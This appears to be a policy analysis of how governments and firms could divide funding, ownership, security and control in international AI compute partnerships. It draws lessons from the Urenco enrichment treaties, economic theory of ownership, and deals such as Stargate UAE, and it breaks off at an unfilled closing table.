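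Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands signed the Treaty of Almelo in March 1970. The text, in the UK government's *Collaboration in the Development and Exploitation of the Gas Centrifuge Process* (1971), creates a Joint Committee with one representative from each government. The committee must be unanimous, and it decides on:

- safeguards, which are checks that nobody diverts uranium to weapons
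- the handling of classified information
- exports of equipment, materials and know-how beyond the three countries
- sites for major plants
- changes to the company's founding documents or ownership.

The committee can give Urenco binding orders, but the company says the committee has no role in daily operations. The British and Dutch governments each own a third of the shares, and the German energy companies E.ON and RWE own the rest. The German government thus owns no shares but has an equal vote on security. Hibbs and Rengifo (2013), in *Would Urenco’s Sale Pose a Proliferation Risk?*, stress that the governments remain responsible for protecting the technology whoever owns the shares.

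The treaty also covers what happens when a member wants more capacity. Urenco must try to meet every order from the three countries. If it can't afford to expand, it must still fill the order as long as the country that wants the capacity, or companies there, cover the costs that Urenco and the other governments won't. A similar clause in an AI partnership would let a smaller partner increase its share of compute by paying for it, if the chips were available.

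After the treaty's first ten years, any member could leave with a year's notice. Its duties on peaceful use, safeguards and secrecy would continue until the governments agreed on new arrangements.

#### Machines the operator cannot examine

In 2005 the three governments and France signed the Treaty of Cardiff. It let the French company Areva buy half of the Enrichment Technology Company (ETC), which develops and makes Urenco's centrifuges, whose design is classified. Under the terms in the UK government's *Collaboration in Centrifuge Technology* (2007), owning shares in ETC gives no access to classified information, but Urenco and Areva are entitled to as many centrifuges as they certify that they need.

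Hibbs and Rengifo describe the enrichment plants as "black boxes" because even the companies that operate them cannot examine the technology inside. There are small exceptions for safety regulators and for people who assemble the centrifuges.

A 1992 agreement with Washington extended the Almelo conditions to a plant in the United States. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission licensed the plant in June 2006, according to the NRC's *Gas Centrifuge Enrichment Facility Licensing*, and it began operating in New Mexico in 2010. Urenco calls it the only operating commercial enrichment plant in the country. The United States hosts the plant and Europeans control the technology, the reverse of the usual position in AI.

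A later agreement, set out in the UK government's *Establishment, Construction and Operation of Uranium Enrichment Installations using Gas Centrifuge Technology* (2012), covers any further American plants that use ETC's centrifuges. The United States may use the technology only for peaceful purposes and may pass it back only to the European partners it came from. An American reviewer must check certain classified operating data before Europeans receive it, to ensure that it contains nothing new to their companies. The duties on peaceful use and secrecy last as long as the technology remains in the United States, even if the agreement expires.

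An AI host could run servers in a similar way, with encrypted weights that its staff could use but not copy. This would give weaker protection, because a thief with model weights can run the model as soon as they have enough chips, while a thief with a centrifuge design still needs years to build a plant. Inspectors can also measure uranium, but they have no equally simple way to check what a government has done with an AI model.

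The equal votes also reflect what each member brought, since all three countries had made progress with centrifuges before they joined forces. A state that offers only a site for a data centre has a much weaker claim to a veto over security or exports.

#### The submarine fuel request

In June 2026 Britain asked Urenco to help it restart production of reactor fuel for its submarines. Britain stopped making highly enriched uranium for military use in 1962 and has since relied on the United States. The International Panel on Fissile Materials' *United Kingdom asks Urenco to support its military enrichment program* (2026) explains that the Treaty of Almelo bars Urenco from making weapons-grade uranium for bombs, but not for submarine reactors. The treaty's ban on members using centrifuges outside the partnership covers only commercial use, so Britain is free to build a separate military plant.

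Neither supervisory committee has explicit power to deny Britain the centrifuges. The partners could block the supply through their votes in ETC, but this would be an internal company decision that might never become public. They seem unlikely to try. The Dutch government told parliament that Urenco had to cooperate. A German state secretary said in July that the British plans were consistent with the treaty, according to Dagens PS's *Tyskland kan köpa uranjätte för 44 miljarder*.

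An AI agreement that restricted only "weapons" and "commercial use" would leave a similar gap. Governments could still use the model for espionage or for planning military operations. If the parties care about such uses, they should name them.

### Who should carry each risk

Planners of public-private partnerships usually try to give each risk to the party best able to manage it. Suppose there is a 30% chance of a construction delay that would cost $500 million. The builder could reduce the chance to 10% by spending $20 million on spare equipment. This would cut the average cost of delay by $100 million, but the builder has a reason to do it only if it must pay for the delay. If the host pays, the builder saves its $20 million and the project is worse off by $80 million on average.

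By the same reasoning, the host government should pay for losses caused by late permits, and the lead government for losses caused by changes to its export rules. A firm that bears the risk of a rule change will charge for it but can do little to prevent it.

Model security is harder to assign. The firm and the governments have to share the work, because a developer controls its staff and software but cannot hold off a foreign intelligence service alone. Belfield wrote in 2024 that no company had reached the third of five security levels defined by the research organisation RAND, at which it could probably stop criminal gangs and disloyal employees. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) cites a RAND finding that developers may be unable to keep model weights from determined states without government help.

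Making the firm pay for a theft is not enough either, because the damage could exceed everything the firm owns, so it would still have too little reason to be careful. Governments therefore need to set standards and inspect the firm.

Responsibilities are simpler to divide for reserved public capacity, the share of compute set aside for public services. The host government can best predict how much compute its hospitals and tax offices will need, so it should pay for the hours it reserves whether or not it uses them. The firm can best prevent breakdowns, so it should compensate the host for any reserved hours it fails to deliver.

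### Who should own what

No contract can cover everything that might happen in twenty years. Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart, in *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership* (1986), treated ownership as the right to decide whatever the contract leaves open. Hart and John Moore developed the theory in *Property Rights and the Nature of the Firm* (1990). Both papers deal with investments that the parties cannot write into a contract, such as the effort engineers put into adapting software to one site. A party that makes such an investment in someone else's asset risks hold-up, in which the owner demands better terms after the investment is made.

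Suppose a firm could spend $30 million on adapting its software, which would make a data centre worth $50 million more. If the host owns the data centre, neither side can use the improvement alone. They split the gain equally, so the firm gets $25 million and does not bother to invest. If the firm owns the data centre, it could earn $40 million of the gain from other customers even without the host. By the bargaining rule in the previous section, it gets

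40 + ½ × (50 − 40) = $45 million,

and the investment is worthwhile. The party whose unwritten investment matters most should therefore be the owner, although the other party will then tend to invest less.

For model weights, this points to the developer, whose research adds far more to a model than anything the host does. The answer is less clear for reserved capacity, because a government that has redesigned its tax system around a block of servers cannot easily undo that work, and the firm could raise the price when the contract ends. The government could protect itself by owning the servers or by securing a right to renew at a price fixed in advance.

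Timothy Besley and Maitreesh Ghatak reached a different result for public goods, which benefit people whether or not they pay. In *Government versus Private Ownership of Public Goods* (2001), they argued that the best owner is the party that values the good most, even if the other party's investment matters more. In their model, party i gets the following from bargaining with party j, before subtracting what it has invested:

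½(θᵢ + θⱼ)B + ½(θᵢ − θⱼ)D

Here θ is how much a party values the good, B is how much of it they produce together, and D is how much the owner could still produce if they stopped cooperating. The second term is negative for the party that cares less. If that party is the owner, its investments raise D a lot and weaken its own bargaining position, because the other party would get most of the benefit anyway. The party that cares less therefore has more reason to invest when the other party is the owner.

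A host government probably values its public services more than a foreign firm does, which is a reason for the government to own the reserved servers. This reasoning about public goods fits servers imperfectly, because two users cannot have the same chip at the same time, even if the services it supports benefit everyone.

Protecting the weights from theft is closer to a public good, since the lead state's allies benefit too. The lead government would probably lose the most from a theft, so it has a good claim to own the systems that monitor security, even if the developer owns the weights.

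### When private operation lowers quality

Hart, Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny asked in *The Proper Scope of Government* (1997) when a government should run a service itself. Their main example was prisons. In their model, a manager can put effort e into cutting costs and effort i into improving quality:

benefit to society = B₀ − b(e) + β(i)

cost = C₀ − c(e)

A manager who puts effort e into cutting costs saves c(e) but lowers quality by b(e), and the contract cannot specify these cuts in advance. The best level of effort for society is where one more unit saves just enough to cover the lost quality and the effort itself, so c′(e) − b′(e) = 1. A private contractor keeps the savings and ignores the lost quality, so it cuts costs beyond that level, until c′(e) = 1.

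A public manager needs approval for changes and keeps less of the gain than a private contractor would, so they have less incentive to cut corners but also less incentive to improve anything. Government operation is therefore most attractive where hidden cost-cutting does serious damage and new ideas matter little. The case for it is stronger for maximum-security prisons than for rubbish collection, because hiring cheaper guards may lead to more violence.

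Model security has the same problem as prison security. A developer can save money by vetting fewer employees or postponing software updates, and nobody may notice until someone steals the weights. But AI depends heavily on new ideas, so a government that ran the whole project might end up with a secure but outdated model. The government could instead let the developer run the project but pay for security separately, at cost, so that the firm would gain nothing by cutting it. Government testers could also try to break in without warning.

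Reserved capacity is better suited to private operation because a government can count the hours it receives. A firm might still put public work on its oldest chips or at the back of the queue, but the contract can largely prevent this by requiring that public work get the same hardware and priority as the work of the firm's best commercial customers.

### What the US government has done before

The United States has used several of these forms for earlier technologies. In *The US Government's Role in Advanced AI Development*, published by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), Anderson-Samways and Delaney examined 35 past American innovations. They counted a project as government-led only if the government both decided when to start and stop development and acquired the result.

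| Class of innovation | Share led by the government |
|---|---|
| Megaprojects costing more than 0.1% of US GDP | 78% |
| Ambitious science and engineering | 63% |
| Technologies with both beneficial and harmful uses | 57% |
| General-purpose technologies | 40% |
| Past AI systems | 23% |

Consortia and private contracts were the most common forms of government-led project, and none of the 35 cases involved nationalising a company partway through. The percentages are rough, since reclassifying a single case could move a share by about ten points. They also require at least 42 entries in total, so some of the 35 cases must appear in more than one class.

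The IAPS researchers then used these cases in a forecasting workshop. Of the 26 people they invited, six professional forecasters and five specialists in US AI policy took part in a three-hour online session. The researchers asked them to assume that by the end of 2035 an American project would build an AI system that speeds up AI research tenfold, and to estimate the chance that a government-led project would build and acquire the first such system.

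Each participant first made an estimate privately. They then saw one another's estimates and reasons under pseudonyms, studied the historical cases, discussed their disagreements and revised their answers. The organisers averaged the results without asking the group to agree.

The average final estimate was 34%, though participants' 90% ranges ran on average from 11% to 61%. Forecasters averaged 28% and policy specialists 40%. Anderson-Samways and Delaney divide the total by form:

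| Form of government-led project | Estimated chance |
|---|---|
| Consortium of several laboratories | 14% |
| Single private contractor | 9% |
| Government laboratory | 4% |
| Company nationalised during development | 4% |
| Company compelled by law | 3% |

A statistical tool that used only historical data and weighted the five classes equally gave a higher figure, 59%. Participants went lower partly because government laboratories are far behind industry, and because AI might advance before the US government had organised a project. The discussion changed few minds, so the estimates mostly reflect what the eleven participants already believed.

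A smaller partner cannot safely plan for only one of these outcomes, so its agreement with a firm should specify what happens to its reserved capacity if the US government takes charge of the firm's models. A government-led project would also have to divide powers internally. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes a board of technical experts with legal authority to block the training of new models, and would let both technical staff and leaders trigger an emergency pause.

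### A model table of responsibilities

The table divides the ten decisions for a hypothetical data centre. The firm is an American developer, and the host has reserved 10% of the capacity for public services.

| Decision | Host government | Lead government | Firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fund | Public grid and reserved servers | Its own inspections | Everything else |
| Own | Land and reserved servers | Security monitoring systems | Building, power connection and other servers |
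| Build | Provides permits and grid power by a fixed date | Issues export licences by a fixed date | Builds the data centre |
| Operate | Trains staff who could run the reserved servers | No role | Runs the site |
| Secure | Guards the site and vets local workers | Sets the standard for protecting weights and inspects | Protects systems, checks suppliers and reports breaches to both governments |
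| Allocate capacity | Chooses who uses the reserved 10% | No role | Sells the other 90% |
| Hold the weights | Open-weight models only | No copy | Frontier models |
| Set rules of use | Applies national law | Lists forbidden uses | Enforces both sets of rules |
| Bear losses | Late permits or power; unused reserved hours | Losses from its own rule changes | Late construction, breakdowns and unsold capacity |
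| End | A year's notice, or after a serious breach | May suspend frontier models for listed security reasons | Two years' notice |

Washington would probably resist paying for losses caused by its own rule changes. If it refuses, the host and the firm should agree how to divide those losses before they occur, because otherwise they will argue about it afterwards.

The host's ownership of the reserved servers could also worry the lead government, since physical access to a machine makes it easier to copy the weights on it. One compromise is for the host to own the servers while the firm keeps the encryption keys and controls access. When the arrangement ends, the firm would delete its frontier models and the host would keep the servers for open-weight models. Secrecy duties would continue, as they do for a state that leaves the Treaty of Almelo.

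### Common faults

#### A duty with no owner

Negotiators can test such a table by working through an event and asking who must act. In the 1970s, for example, the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan stole centrifuge designs while working for a Dutch subcontractor. Hibbs and Rengifo trace secret nuclear programmes in Pakistan, Libya and Iran to this theft. Khan's equivalent at a data centre might be a technician from the company that maintains the cooling system. If the firm vets only its own employees and the host vets only its guards, nobody vets the technician.

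A cell marked "shared" can hide the same problem, because each party may expect the other to act. The Treaty of Cardiff avoids this by requiring each government to name one agency to protect classified information on its territory. If such information goes missing, that agency must promptly inform the other governments' agencies.

#### Two parties with a veto

Hart and Moore found that giving more than one party a veto over the same asset weakens the incentive to invest in it, because each can hold up the others. The protection from a veto over security decisions may be worth some delay, but a veto over ordinary business is harder to justify.

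Urenco's owners have tried for years to change who holds its shares. In 2013 the Dutch government agreed to sell its stake only if the three governments could veto later sales, dismiss directors and suspend shareholders' voting rights. Other owners and potential buyers warned that these powers would deter purchasers. In 2016 talks on a new structure collapsed because E.ON and RWE would not accept a deal that ruled out a stock market listing, as Sterling and Steitz reported in *Urenco restructuring collapses as German owners block deal*.

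The two companies still owned their third in November 2026. According to dpa-AFX's *'Welt': Bund könnte Eons und RWEs Anteil an Urenco für 4 Milliarden* (2026), the German government had apparently budgeted €4 billion to buy their stake. The companies were reportedly uneasy about Urenco's growing military work. Neither they nor the ministries confirmed the plan.

Urenco's board kept running the plants during the owners' dispute over shares, and the business continued to grow. Urenco's *Half Year 2026 Unaudited Financial Results* (2026) reports orders worth €27.3 billion and plans to expand its American capacity by nearly 50%.

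A deadline can also limit the harm a veto does. Under the Treaty of Almelo, a member that wants to start new commercial centrifuge research must first offer the project to the joint company. If the company has not accepted within four months, the member may go ahead alone. An AI agreement could treat an export or security request as approved, or as refused, if a government does not answer in time. The parties should choose whichever default would do less damage if it turned out to be wrong.

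#### Public losses with private control

A government that guarantees a firm's debts can encourage it to build a data centre that is not worth its cost. Suppose a site costs $10 billion. The firm puts in $2 billion and borrows $8 billion with a government guarantee. There is a 60% chance that the site will be worth $14 billion and a 40% chance that it will be worth only $3 billion. Leaving out interest, its average value is

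0.6 × 14 + 0.4 × 3 = $9.6 billion,

so the project loses $0.4 billion on average. But the firm keeps $6 billion after repaying the loan if the site succeeds, and loses only its $2 billion if it fails. Its average return is 0.6 × 6 = $3.6 billion, so it wants to build. The government expects to lose 0.4 × 5 = $2 billion.

Making the firm share the loss would deter it from building only if it had to cover more than 80% of the $5 billion shortfall. If it covered half, its average return would still be $2.6 billion on its $2 billion investment.

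A host that cannot get such terms should keep the right to approve each expansion it guarantees. It could also take a share of the profits, which would compensate it for the risk but leave the firm to decide how much risk to take.

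## How current AI compute agreements divide the work

In May 2025, the United States and the United Arab Emirates announced the US-UAE AI Acceleration Partnership. It includes a campus near Abu Dhabi planned to hold 5 gigawatts of data centres. The first gigawatt, called Stargate UAE, is one of the largest AI data centre projects outside the United States. Outsiders know the terms only from announcements, American export rules and news reports that rely on unnamed officials, so they can fill in only part of the list of ten decisions.

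### Stargate UAE

In the table, "reported" means that journalists have described something the parties have not published.

| Decision | What is known | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Fund | About $30 billion in total | Total reported, split undisclosed |
| Own | G42, an Emirati AI company, develops the site; owner of the servers unknown | Partly public |
| Build | G42's subsidiary Khazna, in five phases | Public |
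| Operate | OpenAI and Oracle | Public |
| Secure | US conditions on chips; Emirati air defences | Conditions undisclosed, defence plans reported |
| Allocate capacity | Large US cloud companies and approved providers | Public, but without percentages |
| Hold the weights | Presumably OpenAI | Undisclosed |
| Set rules of use | US export rules, Emirati law, and a promise to cut AI ties with China | Laws public, promise reported |
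| Bear losses | Unknown | Undisclosed |
| End | Washington can withdraw chip approvals; the firms' exit terms are unknown | Partly public |

The cost comes from Reuters' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*. It matches Epoch AI's estimate for a gigawatt that includes power for cooling and other overheads.

G42 builds the campus but cannot freely choose who uses it. The US Department of Commerce's announcement, *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025), reserves the computing for large American cloud companies and other approved providers. Commerce secretary Howard Lutnick said Washington would authorise such a data centre only if it worked with US-approved operators and cloud companies (The National, 2025). The UAE will therefore get much of its computing as a customer of American firms. Oracle's chairman, Larry Ellison, says the finished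 gigawatt could connect every Emirati government agency and business to the most advanced models, but no public document guarantees the UAE a fixed share of the computing.

The only figures for the UAE's share are unconfirmed. Arab Times carried a Reuters report that the country might import up to 500,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year. According to other reports at the time, G42 would get a fifth of them and the rest would go to American companies' data centres in the UAE.

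#### OpenAI for Countries

OpenAI offers partnerships to governments under the name OpenAI for Countries, and Stargate UAE was the first. OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UAE* describes a data centre in the UAE, nationwide access to ChatGPT, and Emirati investment in Stargate sites in the United States. OpenAI hoped to sign ten partnerships in an initial phase, though its projects in Norway and Britain have since stalled.

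These agreements with OpenAI combine a purchase of AI services with an investment. The host country gets a data centre and a supplier, but the public terms give it no vote on how OpenAI develops or releases models. OpenAI also coordinates the agreements with the US government, so a government that signs one still has to deal with Washington, even if its negotiators talk mostly to the company.

#### Chip licences

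The UAE received American chips in stages. In November 2025, six months after the framework, Washington allowed G42 and Saudi Arabia's state-backed AI company Humain to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips each. Each allotment was 7% of the yearly number in the Reuters report. The US Department of Commerce's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* made the approvals conditional on "rigorous security and reporting requirements". *Nvidia Chip Sales to G42, Humain Approved by Commerce Department* (Pietsch, 2025) adds that the department's export control bureau would monitor compliance. The announcement did not specify the requirements. The Middle East Institute's *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE Saudi Arabia* (2026) raises the idea of publicising them as part of a clear roadmap for exports to the Gulf, which would also show other states what they would have to accept.

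By May 2026 the first chips had arrived, according to the Emirati ambassador in Washington. A new American rule then took effect on 10 July. The Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026) keeps the licence requirement for advanced AI chips sent to the UAE but exempts some recipients:

- Emirati government agencies, including the armed forces, but not state-owned companies or government contractors
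- eight American companies and their subsidiaries
- two Emirati companies, for a limited time.

Mondaq's *BIS Upgrades The UAE From Country Group D To Country Group A* names the eight as Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI. The Emirati companies, G42 and its subsidiary Core42, have 270 days, until 6 April 2027, to become American companies. If they do not, they must apply for approval, and US officials will consider American security interests and the companies' record of compliance.

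The exemption for government agencies may be the UAE's most useful gain. Ministries can now buy chips for their own servers without waiting for a licence, which would help the country build a fallback for essential services. The deadline for G42 is harder for the UAE to accept. Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed Al Nahyan, the country's national security adviser and the president's brother, controls the company. If G42 became American, the UAE's main builder would come more directly under US law.

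Washington can also take these privileges back. It issued the rule without a public comment period, on the grounds that such export rules are exempt from the usual procedure, and put it into effect immediately. It could presumably tighten the rule the same way. Nothing made public gives the UAE a vote like the one each government has under the Treaty of Almelo.

The rule also shows that a partner can earn access to compute through unrelated contributions. Washington justified the rule partly by the UAE's status as a major defence partner and its role in Operation Epic Fury, the American campaign against Iran. Saudi Arabia's Humain had received the same chip allowance as G42 in November, but the July rule covers only the UAE.

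#### What the UAE gave in return

The UAE agreed to invest in American data centres as well as its own. A White House fact sheet from May 2025 described a commitment to invest in, build or finance American sites at least as large and powerful as those in the UAE. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026) says the UAE has reaffirmed its promise of "matching investments". No schedule or sum for these investments is public.

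If the UAE paid for everything itself, each $30 billion gigawatt it built at home would commit it to investing roughly another $30 billion in the United States. The UAE would own a share of the American sites or earn interest on its loans, so the commitment is not a fee, but it does limit where the country can invest. The condition also gives Washington an answer to the objection that data centres in the Gulf take capital away from building in the United States.

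Reuters reports that the UAE also agreed to cut its AI ties with China. The scope of this promise is unclear. In September 2025, four months after the framework, Abu Dhabi's AI university and G42 released K2 Think, a model built on Qwen, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba. CNAS's *Sovereign AI's Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (2026) lists the UAE among five countries with government-backed models based on Qwen. The promise may cover chips, data centres and joint work with Chinese companies but not models that anyone can download.

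The Emirati ambassador calls the policy a deliberate choice: "We are not hedging." The UAE thus gave up part of its outside option well before it had the chips, because the July rule came more than a year after the framework. Washington could check the UAE's conduct before making each new concession, while the UAE had to trust that the next one would come.

Some of the trust-building started earlier, in April 2024, when Microsoft agreed to invest $1.5 billion in G42. The companies accepted binding standards on cybersecurity, export controls and data protection in an assurance agreement that the US and UAE governments helped shape. The UAE Embassy's *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership* also describes a monitoring system that G42 is testing. It uses cryptography to track the work done on a cluster and gives US partners a live view of who is using American chips.

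Such a system could give AI partnerships something like the Treaty of Almelo's uranium inspections. However, the embassy is promoting the partnership, and a US official calls the scheme voluntary. Knowing that an approved customer ran a job also does not show whether the customer's purpose was harmless.

#### What is running

Reports differ on how much of Stargate UAE is finished. In October 2025 G42 expected to complete the first 200 megawatts in 2026 and the full gigawatt within three years, according to The National's *Stargate UAE progress* (2025). On 27 October 2026 The National's *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (2026) still described the 200 megawatts as expected that year and said it was unclear how far the work had progressed. El Colombiano's *¿Por qué ni la guerra frena el auge de la inteligencia artificial* describes this phase as almost finished. The embassy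 gives a higher figure, 500 megawatts in 2026, without explaining the difference. The other 4 gigawatts of the campus are only planned.

A smaller system is already working. CNAS's *The Rise of Sovereign AI* lists an Abu Dhabi government cloud with more than 4,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips. Oracle operates the cloud on infrastructure from G42's subsidiary Core42. At about two kilowatts per chip, including cooling, it would draw roughly 8 megawatts, or 4% of the power for Stargate UAE's first phase.

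The host's main job is to supply electricity. The National compares the plans with the UAE's consumption of about 173 terawatt-hours in 2025, of which data centres used 3. Running at full load all year, the first gigawatt would use

1 gigawatt × 8,760 hours = 8.76 terawatt-hours,

almost three times as much as all the country's data centres use now. The full campus would use about 44, a quarter of national consumption. State-backed companies are building a $6.1 billion solar and battery project that should deliver a steady gigawatt from 2027, and a one-gigawatt gas plant for data centres. They also plan much of the transmission and demand themselves. The National considers this coordination harder for competitors to copy than the energy itself, which fits the earlier finding that speed is worth more to a developer than cheap power.

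The war with Iran has made security a much larger part of the host's work. A month after the attacks on Amazon's data centres, an Iranian military video named Stargate UAE as a possible target. Six people told Reuters that the UAE was revising its plans, and four of them expected a network of sites across the country instead of a single campus. Officials were considering air defences, underground buildings and, for the most sensitive data, facilities inside mountains. G42 says work is progressing as planned.

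Dispersing the campus would make it harder to destroy but more expensive, since each site would need its own grid connection, cooling and backup power. Large training runs work best with the chips close together, so a dispersed campus would suit inference better than training. The parties have not disclosed who would pay for the extra protection, and a contract signed before the war may not specify this.

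#### The November 2026 agreements

On 2 November 2026 OpenAI signed four agreements in Abu Dhabi. One brings its models to the state oil company ADNOC. Under another, the investment company Mubadala will use them to analyse investments. Under the third, the Abu Dhabi government will turn some of its regulations into a form that AI systems can apply when helping officials assess permits. The last is a five-year agreement with Inception42, a G42 subsidiary, to spread the use of AI in government, business and education. WAM's *UAE sets global model in harnessing AI for societal progress* (2026) traces the cooperation to talks in 2023 about whether there would be enough chips and energy.

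The permit system is already in use for food imports. Khaleej Times' *Abu Dhabi Crown Prince meets OpenAI's Sam Altman* (2026) reports that each assessment cites the relevant regulation and that officials remain responsible for the decision. The computing takes place in Emirati data centres, as it will for ADNOC, so the servers there must be able to use OpenAI's model weights, at least in encrypted form. The public accounts do not cover who holds the encryption keys or what would happen to the weights if the partnership ended.

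*OpenAI firmó cuatro acuerdos en Abu Dabi mientras busca miles de millones* (Infobae, 2026) reports that the official statement gives no contract values. At the time, OpenAI was asking Emirati state investors for billions of dollars. Abu Dhabi's MGX was among the possible investors in a funding round that could value OpenAI at more than $1.4 trillion. *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment* (Lee, 2026) puts the round at $20–30 billion.

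At that valuation, $30 billion would buy the new investors a combined stake of about 2% in the company. MGX could not expect much power from such a small share, but the Abu Dhabi government may have used OpenAI's need for money when it negotiated the other contracts. Outsiders cannot tell whether the government got a lower price or better access without seeing those contracts.

### Publicly funded computing in Britain

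The British government pays for research computers and leaves most commercial data centres to private companies. Its largest AI research machine, Isambard-AI, cost £225 million and has 5,448 Nvidia chips. Hewlett Packard Enterprise built it, and the University of Bristol runs it. Isambard-AI and Dawn, a smaller machine in Cambridge, form the AI Research Resource, which gives computing time to researchers and start-ups. In 2025 the government promised to expand this resource twentyfold by 2030.

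Most of the ten questions have simple answers under this arrangement. Public money buys the machine, a British university operates it, and a public body decides who may use it. No American company can sell the time to somebody else. But Isambard-AI is small by commercial standards. It needs around 5 megawatts, and the first phase of Stargate UAE alone would draw about forty times as much.

For larger sites, Britain has created AI growth zones, where the government helps with planning permission and grid connections and companies pay for the data centres. Some zones will also get cheaper electricity. The government takes little financial risk but gains no automatic right to use the computing power. It could have asked for reserved capacity in return for a fast grid connection.

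Britain also wants to become less dependent on foreign hardware. In November 2025 the government offered to be the first customer for British AI chips, with up to £100 million for products that meet an agreed standard. The chip designer bears the risk of failure, because the government pays only if the chip meets the standard. The money is too little to replace Nvidia, but it might help a start-up prove itself to private customers.

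Until then, Britain relies on an American enforcement policy. US regulations still require a licence worldwide for the most advanced AI chips, but the Commerce Department has announced that it enforces this only for certain groups of countries and for companies with headquarters or parent companies in China and some other states. Britain is outside those groups, so it can buy freely, but Washington could end that with new guidance.

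### The EU's co-funded gigafactories

The European Union shares the cost of its planned gigafactories with member states and companies. It can pay up to 17% of the capital cost of each gigafactory's computing equipment, and the participating member states must contribute at least as much. If both paid 17%, private investors would cover the remaining 66%. This fits the overall plan, in which a third of the €30 billion is public money.

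If the €30 billion were spread evenly over seven sites, each would get about €4.3 billion. The EU would pay about €0.7 billion of that, the member states together another €0.7 billion, and investors €2.8 billion. The investors would carry most of the commercial risk and would probably want most of the control. If the public share of computing time matched the public share of funding, it would be about a third, more than three times the 10% reserve in the model table.

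Europe's existing public supercomputers work differently. Adastra2, a French machine in the CNAS index, belongs to GENCI, the national agency for scientific computing. A public computing centre in Montpellier runs it, and French researchers apply for time through a national system. With 112 AMD processors drawing less than 40 kilowatts, it is a research tool, too small to serve a country's hospitals or companies. The EU is also funding larger "AI factories", such as 1HealthAI in Spain, a $97 million centre for health research.

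In 2025 the European Commission received 76 expressions of interest in the gigafactories from groups in 16 member states, and in January 2026 the EU changed its rules so that it could co-fund them. Each year of delay lets American companies extend their lead. But no gigafactory has been built yet, so governments still have time to settle who may use the machines and what happens if a private owner sells its share, perhaps to an American cloud company.

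### The US Department of Energy's partnerships

The US government makes similar agreements at home. In October 2025 the Department of Energy announced two AI supercomputers with the chip designer AMD, Lux and Discovery, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, backed by about $1 billion in public and private money. The department then announced two more with Nvidia and Oracle at Argonne National Laboratory near Chicago. Solstice should have 100,000 Blackwell chips, about 25 times as many as the Abu Dhabi government cloud, and Equinox should have 10,000.

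Governments usually buy their supercomputers outright. An official said that in the new partnerships, the department hosts the machines, the companies supply the equipment and much of the capital, and both sides share the computing power. The announcements did not include the size of each side's share.

The department resembles a host state in some ways, since it offers land, electricity and skilled staff to companies that own the technology. But it also owns the laboratories and belongs to the government that makes the export rules. An American company that broke its promise would risk damaging its relations with its most important regulator. A smaller partner that copied the contract would not get this protection.

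The arrangement gets machines to scientists quickly, and it suits research because a delayed experiment does little harm. A tax office would need firmer terms, because a contract that only mentions "sharing" doesn't settle who gets the chips when both sides want them at the same time.

### A model that South Korea can keep

South Korea's government has helped companies develop their own models. The terms are unusually well documented for one of these models, A.X K1, which was developed by a group led by the telecoms company SK Telecom. The government gave grants, and SK Telecom bought the Nvidia chips itself. The group trained the model from scratch over about 73 days, using 1,024 chips at first and 1,536 later. It then published the weights under a licence that lets anyone use, change and redistribute them.

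This gives the public a lasting benefit even though a private company owns the hardware. If SK Telecom lost interest, a ministry could keep running its copy of the model on other servers. Washington could restrict new chip sales to South Korea but could not recall the model. The drawback of this independence is weaker performance, since all the government-backed models of this kind that CNAS tracks are far behind the frontier.

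### How common foreign partners are

Most governments that invest in "sovereign" AI still work with foreign companies. CNAS tracks sovereign AI projects in an index first published in April 2026. Its methods note, *Sovereign AI Index* (2026), sets three conditions for inclusion. A government must support the project with money or other resources, the project must aim to strengthen the country's own AI capacity, and it must involve real investment in computing, models or data. Where budgets are public, the minimum public contribution is $2 million for infrastructure and $250,000 for models and data. The index excludes the United States and China, as well as projects announced before December 2022 unless they have since received new AI investment.

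In April, 69% of the projects had at least one disclosed foreign partner. After an August update, which covered 184 projects in 67 countries, the share was 63%. About four-fifths of the projects with a foreign partner, or roughly half of all projects, involve an American company. Nvidia supplies the chips for 45% of the infrastructure projects.

These numbers depend on how CNAS defines a partner. It counts any company whose technology a project depends on, even if the company only sold chips and signed no partnership. But a project can also appear to have no foreign partner because it has not disclosed its suppliers. Spain's 1HealthAI lists only Spanish and EU organisations, but the index has no information on which chips it will use, and they could easily be American. So the fall from 69% to 63% may partly reflect missing information, especially as many of the new projects are at an early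 stage.

The index also leaves out governments that only buy access to a commercial AI service. Including them would probably raise the American share. Its investment totals also need careful reading, because they mix announced plans with money already spent. For example, the index lists a budget of $3.54 billion for the Abu Dhabi government cloud, or about $885,000 per chip. That is far too much for the chips alone, and the total matches the 13 billion dirhams that Abu Dhabi set aside for its whole digital government strategy.

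CNAS interprets the results in two ways. The first is that countries are managing their dependence. Full independence is impossible even for the United States, so governments choose which parts of the system to control and import the rest. The Swiss canton of Ticino, for example, adapted Switzerland's publicly funded Apertus model to translate confidential documents. Apertus is well behind the frontier, but the adapted version did this job better than a Meta model.

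The second interpretation is that countries have only moved their dependence elsewhere. A government that builds a data centre to avoid an American cloud company still needs American chips to fill it. Lawfare's *The Sovereignty Gap in U.S. AI Statecraft* (2026) makes a similar point about Washington's offer to help other countries build sovereign AI. Partners can decide how to set up a system and what rules apply to it, but the chips, frontier models and cloud services underneath remain American or under American control.

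Both descriptions are accurate, but they understate how quickly a supplier can do harm. A cloud company can cut off a customer within minutes, whereas purchased chips may work for several years after their designer refuses to sell more. Moving from rented computing to purchased chips therefore gives a customer more time to respond, even if every chip still comes from Nvidia, but it does not secure access to frontier models.

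CNAS concludes that Washington should stop hoping for full adoption of American AI abroad and make access more predictable. This would also serve U.S. interests, since fear of being cut off is one reason more countries now train models from scratch. Such models make up about 40% of the model projects in the index.

The final table shows who could interrupt each project. Several entries are based on plans or on the usual practice for that kind of project, because the contracts are not public.

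| Project | Owner | Operator | Who controls its use | Who can stop it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
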